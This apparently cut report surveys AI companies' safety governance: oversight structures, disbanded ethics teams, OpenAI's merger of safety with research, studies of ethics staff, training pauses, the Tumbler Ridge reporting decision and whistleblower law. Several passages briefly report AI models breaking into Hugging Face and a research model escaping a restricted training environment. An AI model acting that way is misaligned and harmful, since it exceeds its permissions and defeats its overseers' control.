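| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, with feedback from staff and sometimes outsiders | The board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the risk reports and the decisions | Whether the officer is a decision-maker or an independent check | 49% |
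| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group advises and the top leadership decides | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | When leaders may decide without the advisory group | 35% |
| Microsoft | Named senior executives are responsible for managing the risks | Internal auditors | What powers the Chief Responsible AI Officer has | 25% |
| Meta | A leadership team decides, with outside experts "where relevant" | No internal audit and little or no role for the board | Who could challenge the leadership team | 15% |
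| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | A governance review, by people the framework does not identify | Which bodies these are and who sits on them | 12% |

Anthropic has a trust that oversees it from outside the board, and none of the other eleven companies clearly described a similar body. Before a model is released, the trust receives a report of the decision, the reasons for it and any objections from staff. This is much weaker than a veto, but it means somebody outside management could object in time.

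Google DeepMind's low score may partly reflect how little it has published about its reviewers. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the third version of the company's framework as the most comprehensive yet, and it covers more kinds of risk than earlier versions. But if a model causes harm, outsiders will find it much harder to work out who accepted the risk at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI.

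The documents also change quickly. Anthropic has since published a third version of its policy, which dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause development even if its competitors did not. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework too.

Many reporting lines are not public. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. A former employee told the newsletter that procedures were hard to follow even from inside, and that it was never clear what the company had promised or "who was working on it". This is a problem for disclosure as well as safety, because an employee who finds a risk has to know whom to tell.

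### Teams that companies have broken up

Several companies have dissolved or merged ethics teams since 2022, sometimes only a year or two after creating them.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff the following month. The layoffs included almost all of a team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms and had published evidence of bias in them.

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 people at its largest, but a reorganisation in 2022 had already reduced it to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into the group building generative AI products.

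OpenAI has reorganised its teams most often:

- **Superalignment** worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI created it in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, as reported in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*.
- **AGI Readiness** advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.
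- **Mission Alignment** promoted the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and moved its seven staff to other teams in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Closing a team does not always end its work, and moving a researcher from a safety team to a product team could even make that person more useful. How many people still do the work, and how much influence they have, would be a better measure than whether the team exists, but companies rarely publish this. One of the few available figures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on which jobs count as AGI safety.

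The three OpenAI teams also mattered in different ways. Data Phoenix quotes the company's description of Mission Alignment as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand its mission, and losing such a team probably has little effect on the checks on a new model. Superalignment was doing research that OpenAI would need later. None of the three had a formal place in the approval process that OpenAI used for Astra. The Preparedness team was central to that process, which is why reports of its closure in August 2026 attracted so much attention.

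### OpenAI merges safety with research

In July 2026 OpenAI put one executive in charge of both its safety teams and much of its research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first on an interim basis, and reported to Glaese.

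In a memo that Zeff obtained for Wired, Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and had much less time between releases, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under a research leader.

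On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in other teams had taken over separate parts of its work, such as biological risks and hacking. OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of its planned stock market listing. The reported closure came weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

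OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for the three main areas of risk all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it. Constantin (2026) added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article based on the Financial Times story. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story at that point.

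In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different kinds of catastrophic risk, but the accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. OpenAI can point to Jain as the person who brings their work together, though it had not named her in that role before the dispute. Constantin argued in an article that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Even if the team still exists, as OpenAI says, it seems to have lost a leader whose only job was to assess severe risks, because Jain also manages all of OpenAI's other safety work.

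The company lost several other senior safety staff around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal left in July and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year in the job. One source described the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Whether or not that is fair, new managers have to learn which promises the company has made and which warnings are unresolved.

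### Should safety be separate from research?

Safety staff who work alongside researchers can influence a model while it is being developed. Chen told Wired that he wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also reported. A reviewer who sees a finished model can recommend a filter or a delay, but cannot easily change what the model learned in training.

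OpenAI's work on Astra supports this argument. Many of the precautions were changes to research, such as isolating training systems from the internet and rewarding models for being honest about what they had done. The precautions also used a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly a fifth as much as running it. A safety team with no say over research might struggle to get that much, while an executive who runs both research and safety can assign it.

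OpenAI's merged organisation also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. This is weak evidence that integration makes a company more cautious, because OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident and outsiders were watching. A delay that outsiders had no reason to expect would be stronger evidence.

The main argument for a separate team is that people judge their own work too kindly. Glaese is responsible for both improving OpenAI's models and making them safe, so a delay for safety also delays her research. She wouldn't necessarily ignore a serious risk. In September she was the executive who told reporters how dangerous Astra could be, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But when the evidence is unclear, an executive with both jobs has a reason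 to read it optimistically. If different people held the two jobs, they would at least have to argue about the evidence in front of someone else.

A separate team can also look at all the risks together. The Hugging Face incident, for example, involved hacking, OpenAI's own security and misaligned behaviour, so a specialist in any one of these subjects could have missed part of the problem. But specialists know their subjects better than a general risk team would, so a company needs both the specialists and someone to combine their findings.

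An independent ethics team can do little if it has no power within the company. Gebru told VentureBeat that companies can point to such a team as proof that they care, without acting on its findings. She wanted some researchers to be independent and others to work inside product teams, but thought that "there's no real independence anywhere", since the company pays all of them. Mitchell also saw value in both arrangements. The people VentureBeat interviewed agreed that no structure works unless senior executives support it.

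The sensible compromise is to have the people who make a model safer work within its development teams, and to have a separate group judge whether it is safe enough. Sony tried a version of this in 2021, with one team researching technical solutions and another assessing products from headquarters. The three lines of defence model rests on the same idea. At an AI company, the separate group could be quite small, because it would not have to invent safeguards or run every test. It would need access to the results, enough expertise to question them, and a leader who does not report to the head of research.

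At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could play this part. The merger makes its leadership more important, because Agarwal, who was running it in 2025, has left. If her successor also reports to Glaese, the same executive oversees the people who build the model, the people who test it and the head of the group that advises on its release. Apart from Glaese's own bosses, the board committee would then be the first check outside her control.

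## Do these teams change what companies release?

Ethics and safety teams change products, but usually in small ways, and mainly when a law, a customer or a scandal gives managers another reason to agree. There is much less evidence that they can stop a release on their own. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with staff and a few cases in which companies held a model back.

### What staff told researchers before 2025

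For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd talked to "ethics owners", their term for people responsible for ethics inside Silicon Valley companies. They found that the work clashed with three beliefs common in the industry: that the most talented people should make the decisions, that technology can fix social problems, and that the market knows best. They also saw a risk that companies would absorb ethics into these beliefs. For example, a company might build a tool to measure bias without asking whether the product should exist.

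Three later studies looked more closely at how the work gets done:

- Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs.
- Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences.
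- Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023, when many companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products.

### Why companies ignore good advice

Ethics staff usually have to persuade product managers, who control the budget, the schedule and the final decision. One scientist who joined a major launch three months before the release date recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

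Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem barely disrupts the product team's work, while a fix might remove a feature or delay the launch. Staff at different companies said the company had already known about some of the faults that made the news after generative AI launches, but had not made them a priority. In those cases the internal team's findings neither changed the product nor reached the public, even though the company had the knowledge that gives rise to a duty to warn.

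Some product managers may not know that their company has a responsible AI team, in which case the team cannot persuade them. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, though the sample is tiny.

Launch deadlines make persuasion harder. Product teams typically plan in cycles of two weeks to three months, and often consult the ethics team near the end, when the model has finished training. By then, collecting better training data is no longer realistic, so the ethics team recommends whatever it can add quickly. One company introduced a blocklist before important public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. Late reviews probably also encourage companies to rely on warnings, since a warning is one of the few things a developer can still add in the last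 week.

Many harms are also hard to measure, and managers judge most proposals by numbers. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that slowing down its platform would cost less than the harm from leaving it alone. He never saw good enough evidence. The harm from misinformation is especially hard to weigh, because a company can measure a rise in engagement within days but has no agreed measure of public trust. Fairness is somewhat easier to measure, but engineers who saw a fairness score would ask whether 80% or 85% was enough, and often nobody could tell them.

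Staff turnover weakens teams that depend on personal relationships. One intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after the interview. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work.

People who raise problems can damage their careers, because companies tend to promote staff for launching products and improving metrics. One trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company because he expected to become its whistleblower if something went wrong near a launch, and he had no protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. If so, raising problems is riskiest for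 the employees most likely to notice some harms.

### What gets through

Legal risk seems to be the most effective argument. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, that overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had set up whole teams to produce legally required documentation.

Ethics staff also succeed by presenting their concerns as problems with the product. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and preferred "I'm here to help you make a better product". A scandal can also help. Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only under outside pressure. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out.

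Some companies made an ethics review a normal part of releasing a product, alongside the privacy and security reviews. At one company the review was optional at first, and ethics staff had to keep asking product teams to take part. It later became compulsory, and reviewers could then require essential changes before a launch.

An ethics team can get part of what it wants even without the final say. In one generative AI launch, the ethics team asked for limits on some sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse the system. The product team refused to restrict a feature it thought would sell but accepted stricter limits elsewhere, which made the product somewhat safer than it would have been without the ethics team.

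Ethics teams have little chance of success when none of these arguments applies. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if fixing a problem would hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

A chatbot that makes things up is a worse product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it, and some interviewees made this argument. But damage to the wider supply of news doesn't make a chatbot less pleasant to use, and American law mostly doesn't cover it. An ethics team would therefore struggle to get a company to act on it, which may help explain why company filings hardly mention it.

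Elections are a partial exception. An engineer who worked on the reliability of information at a social media company said that product teams cooperated more during elections and periods of unrest. The engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content at such times led to a broader project. But the engineer could not get support for promoting better local civic content, because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main goals.

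### Has the picture changed?

Companies now treat responsible AI work as a normal job more often than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, fairness testing often depended on an enthusiastic individual, and many developers had never done any. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated roles, regular testing and internal audits. Some companies include documentation in staff performance targets. In one study, 26 people interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

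However, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. That count covers the whole period, so it cannot show whether the problem has become less common, but papers from 2024 and 2025 still report it. In some of these, staff said they only had time to test for bias superficially. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly reports that many more people have official responsibility for the work but leaders still resist it.

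Generative AI has also made it less clear who should deal with a problem. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers tended to assume that someone else was handling responsible AI, especially if their leaders had not said that everyone shared the responsibility. They also lacked information about the models they were building on. Better disclosure by the developers of those models would help product managers allow for the models' faults.

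Deng and colleagues found few studies of generative AI and call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Conditions there could be better, because these companies employ many safety specialists, or worse, because they compete to release new models quickly. The review's findings are fairly critical of the industry, even though five of its nine authors work for Microsoft.

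### The people researchers cannot reach

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees through recommendations from earlier ones, which can produce a group of like-minded colleagues.

The interviews may make ethics teams look weaker than they are, because frustrated employees have more reason to talk to a researcher. But the interviews could also miss the worst cases, because people who know of them may have signed strict confidentiality agreements.

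Few executives or senior managers took part, so the studies mostly lack the views of the people who accepted or rejected the advice. Many ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. These staff could easily underestimate their influence, for example if a manager quietly dropped a plan after reading their report. They could also overestimate it by taking credit for a change a manager had already decided to make.

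Interviews show how people experience their work, but measuring an ethics team's effect would require comparing similar companies with and without such a team. Only two of the 161 studies in the review included controlled experiments.

The harms a safety team prevents are hard to count. If the team persuades a developer to remove a feature that would have given people dangerous medical advice, there are no injured users, and an executive looking for savings sees the team's salaries but not the injuries it prevented. A year without incidents could mean that the team did its job well or that there was little risk to begin with.

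A company could learn more by recording every recommendation its ethics team makes and checking what happened when managers rejected one. If the faults the team predicted kept appearing in those products, that would be a good sign that its advice was worth following. This method would be better than relying on memory, but still imperfect, because managers probably reject advice more often when the danger seems small.

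### Why OpenAI paused its training

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, it attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September, it linked the pause itself to the incident, and said it had used the time to make its training systems more secure. The August statement alone could give the impression that an internal risk rating stopped the training.

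The rating itself had effects. After OpenAI announced its preliminary conclusion about Astra, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools and required its strictest security for work on Astra. On 18 August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to meet the new standard. OpenAI also delayed parts of the release and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

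These restrictions are better evidence of internal influence than the pause is. The Hugging Face incident was public knowledge, but outsiders had no way to find out how good an unreleased model was at hacking. OpenAI's own evaluators and experts had to find that out, and the company could have interpreted their results in a way that suited it better.

Outside pressure may have made OpenAI more cautious. After the summer's security incidents, American lawmakers were calling for new measures, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, according to a page from Rep. Lieu's office. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another accident would have been embarrassing.

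OpenAI did not say in its accounts of 18 August and 1 September what its Safety Advisory Group recommended for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much the group's advice mattered. The leaders may have followed it exactly, or they may have chosen a shorter or longer delay than the group wanted.

Some people doubted that safety was the real reason for the pause. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) that internet users had asked what evidence would let them check OpenAI's claims. One suggested that AI companies might start using safety as an excuse when training runs go badly. OpenAI restarted its largest run only after introducing the new requirements, as one would expect after a pause for safety, but a company repairing an ordinary technical fault might have done the same.

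The cost is also uncertain. OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the hack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Yicai put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, so even the higher figure is about 0.2% of that. The delay could have been far more expensive, especially as investors were already disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic. But Sam Altman said the company still expected to release a new model soon, and that the pause would affect later ones.

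OpenAI paused training again in September after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Both pauses followed accidents. These are only two cases, but they suggest that OpenAI stops training more readily after an accident than when its staff predict one.

### Caution at Anthropic and Google

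In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It is encouraging that someone in charge of products defended the restrictions, but her comment does not show who first argued for them, or whether the company was more worried about hackers or about being blamed for what hackers did.

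Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in slowing down that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development two months earlier. These positions are compatible, because a global pause would also stop Anthropic's competitors, while a company that pauses alone falls behind. Anthropic's safeguards may also have been better than OpenAI's. Outsiders couldn't tell from the decision to continue whether the safety staff had agreed with it.

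The clearest example of internal rules blocking a release at Google is Megan Garcia's allegation that they kept the company from releasing a chatbot in 2021. If the allegation is true, the rules probably mattered more than outside pressure, since the public was paying little attention to chatbots at the time. The chatbot's creators later founded Character.AI, so Google's caution kept one product off the market but didn't stop them from building a similar one elsewhere.

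### Is it ethics washing?

Ethics washing means exaggerating a company's commitment to ethics to improve its reputation. Critics say ethics teams help companies do this by publishing principles and holding workshops while the products stay the same.

Sociologists call the gap between what an organisation says and what it does "decoupling". Sometimes a company has a rule that nobody follows. In other cases, everyone follows the rule but it achieves nothing, as when every product team completes a risk assessment and then releases its product unchanged. The second kind is harder for outsiders to detect because the paperwork is genuine.

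Empty procedures can also protect a company from criticism it deserves. Deng and colleagues compare AI ethics with the history of American anti-discrimination law, where companies set up formal procedures and courts treated these as evidence of proper care, even if little else had changed. Something similar could happen with the safety frameworks that California now requires, because a company can easily comply with its own framework if the framework promises little.

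Ali and colleagues found that the ethics staff they met sometimes got products changed, though the results depended heavily on who was involved. They therefore reject an "overly simplistic" view of ethics washing. Ahlawat and colleagues call the usual outcome "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of something that a company can launch. They think ethics staff can improve products, but that companies rarely let them go beyond legal compliance and product quality.

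A weak ethics team is usually better than none. It can add a filter, win a compromise, or find faults that the company would otherwise not know about and so could not disclose. But it could do more harm than good if regulators or customers mistake it for a strong team and relax their scrutiny. The charge of ethics washing is therefore fairest when it concerns a company's claims about its team, and is often unfair to the people who work there.

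After discussing their early findings at a workshop, Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at different levels of a company the power to veto a project. This would give employees authority they lack, but they might still be afraid to use the veto, or be unable to prove that a harm was serious enough to justify it. Some ethics staff also do not want to make the final decision. One scientist, who had three months before a launch, was frustrated when product teams put speed first, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

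A more modest reform would leave decisions with product managers but require them to write down their reasons when they reject a safety recommendation. Deng and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators require companies to justify such trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

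## What can staff do when the company does not act on their warnings?

Staff who think their company is ignoring a danger can keep raising it internally, tell someone outside the company, or resign. Telling someone outside is often the riskiest choice, because American law protects it only in fairly narrow circumstances.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later the user killed eight people.

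OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of someone being seriously hurt. It had found no credible or imminent planning, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Under a rule like this, a company would rightly not report someone for writing violent fiction, because the threat would not be credible. But it could also fail to report someone who really meant to shoot people, if they mentioned no date and the danger therefore did not seem imminent.

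There are decent reasons for a high threshold. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a low threshold could expose people to police investigations over what they write in private, and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Many users feel the same way, and people were furious when OpenAI revealed later that summer that it might pass threats to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*).

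OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. On 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary said that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June. This supports the employees who wanted to call the police, although OpenAI made that judgement knowing what the user went on to do.

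O'Leary's letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed its rule before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old one. Solomon later asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

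Sam Altman apologised in April in a letter published by the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

It is hard to say whether a call would have prevented the killings. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province's lawsuit asserts a single phone call could have done so, but the local police already knew the user. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have made them look again, or it might only have added to the concerns they already had on file.

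### Who overruled whom?

The people who sued OpenAI in September give a more damaging account than the newspapers did, alleging that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but was overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this. He said that the investigators report to him, and that neither public relations nor the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, played any part in the decision.

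How one judges OpenAI depends heavily on whose account is right. If the plaintiffs are right, people whose job was to protect the company's image decided a question of public safety, whereas if Kwon is right, the company applied a strict rule to a hard case and got a terrible result. In both accounts, nobody outside OpenAI learned of the disagreement before the shooting.

An employee who disagreed could hardly have called the police on their own initiative, because that would have meant handing over a user's private conversations after the company had decided not to. American privacy law lets communications providers release messages to the authorities in a life-threatening emergency, but it leaves that choice to the provider, and it is unclear how far the law covers chatbots.

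Geist thinks we should judge a company by its process and whether it followed that process, and wants companies to publish their thresholds and yearly totals of their reports to the police. Outsiders could then argue about the threshold before somebody dies. But totals would not help an employee who is worried about one user this week. To help in such cases, a company could let staff who disagree with a decision send the case to a reviewer outside the usual chain of command, who has to answer within a day or so.

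### Google and the "stochastic parrots" paper

Employees who want to warn the public often need their employer's permission to publish. In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The paper argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from online text. It also warned that their output is so fluent that readers may think a person meant it, which propagandists could exploit.

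Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied with a list of conditions, including being told who had objected, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google wrote back that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave most of Google's side of the argument. He said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks, and that it ignored too much relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient and less biased. These are reasonable concerns for a company whose name is on a paper. But colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper rather than withdraw it.

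Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her the next month, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, because someone who thinks their employer is mistreating a colleague will want to keep evidence, and that evidence usually belongs to the employer.

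"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021, and the row over it probably brought it many more readers than it would otherwise have had. The case is a poor guide to how well a company can suppress research, because Gebru was already well known. A junior researcher told to withdraw a paper might have done so, and nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

Companies need some control over publication, for instance to protect users' data or withhold details that would help attackers. A fair rule might let them remove such material but not block a paper because they dislike its conclusions. If a company thinks the research is bad, it could let the researchers publish without the company's name on the paper, or publish its own reply.

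### Meta's research on teenagers

Frances Haugen, who had worked on election misinformation at Facebook, now Meta, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to journalists, Congress and the SEC. The most famous were about Instagram and teenagers, including a slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Facebook answered that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the same research, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. It also said that some of the studies were very small. These are good points, and surveys that ask teenagers what makes them unhappy can't show what actually does. Still, Facebook could have published the research itself and made these points alongside it, so that parents learned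 both the finding and its limits.

Haugen's leak had some effect. Within weeks, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In the lawsuits over young users, Meta reached a settlement only in August 2026, almost five years after the leak.

The leak may also have discouraged companies from researching the risks of their products. In 2025, current and former Meta staff alleged that its lawyers had restricted research into children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied. If leaks make companies stop researching risks, a whistleblower who informs the public about one risk can make the next one harder to find. Keeping quiet would not solve that problem, since research that nobody acts on or publishes protects very few people. Giving companies a duty to look for risks would do more to solve it.

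### Confidentiality and the "right to warn"

Most employees of AI companies sign confidentiality agreements. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that staff who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known that departing staff could lose their shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreement.

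The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away people's shares for it;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
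- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last promise is the most demanding for companies. If an employee alone decides when the other channels have failed, the promise could cover almost any leak. An independent body would help, because staff could show confidential material to someone qualified without making it public. The letter also noted that ordinary whistleblower rules mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI, including manipulation and misinformation, were not illegal.

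### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Companies above the law's revenue threshold must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally brief their directors on reports every quarter. An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees.

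The table compares SB 53 with other laws that might help, and with the main federal whistleblower bill for AI, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
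| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| Federal securities law | People who report to the SEC | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
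| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, and a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies often use them to review content. It might not cover an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job, and it does not protect anyone who takes a warning to a journalist, a university or a non-profit evaluator.

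It would also have done little for the employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge user, even if it had been in force at the time. Eight deaths are far below its threshold of more than 50, and the Canadian police are not among those staff may tell. The general California law covers many more employees, but they would have needed reasonable grounds to think that OpenAI was breaking a law by staying silent, and courts have yet to decide whether it was.

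Grassley's bill would help more in cases like this, because it would cover dangers to public safety that are neither catastrophic nor illegal. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. But courts would have to decide what counts as a "substantial and specific" danger, and that wording could exclude a slow harm that affects everybody a little.

### Would the law protect someone who reported misinformation?

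**Employees' options for reporting misinformation depend mostly on whether it breaks a law other than SB 53.** An employee who finds that a chatbot gets one in five questions about medicines wrong, while the company advertises it as reliable, could report this to California's attorney general as suspected consumer deception. The state's general whistleblower law would probably protect them. SB 53 would not, because wrong answers given to many separate people do not meet its definition of a catastrophe.

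Now suppose the employee learns that the same chatbot has made local news harder to find, so readers know less about their councils. The company has made no false claim and broken no obvious law. In the United States, an employee who reported this to the attorney general would be relying mainly on the company's goodwill.

Staff can also complain to the securities regulator if the company has misled investors. Haugen's complaints to the SEC accused Facebook of doing so, including over how it dealt with misinformation. An employee of a listed developer could make a similar complaint if the company's filings contained a false statement about the problem. However, this protects the public only indirectly, and a company that had said nothing about the problem might not have broken securities law.

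Europe is the most promising place to report political manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to assess harmful manipulation, so an employee who discovered that a company was secretly steering users' political views could plausibly report a breach of the AI Act. The EU's Whistleblower Directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities did not act in time. It is less clear how much these rules would help an employee in San Francisco.

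### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

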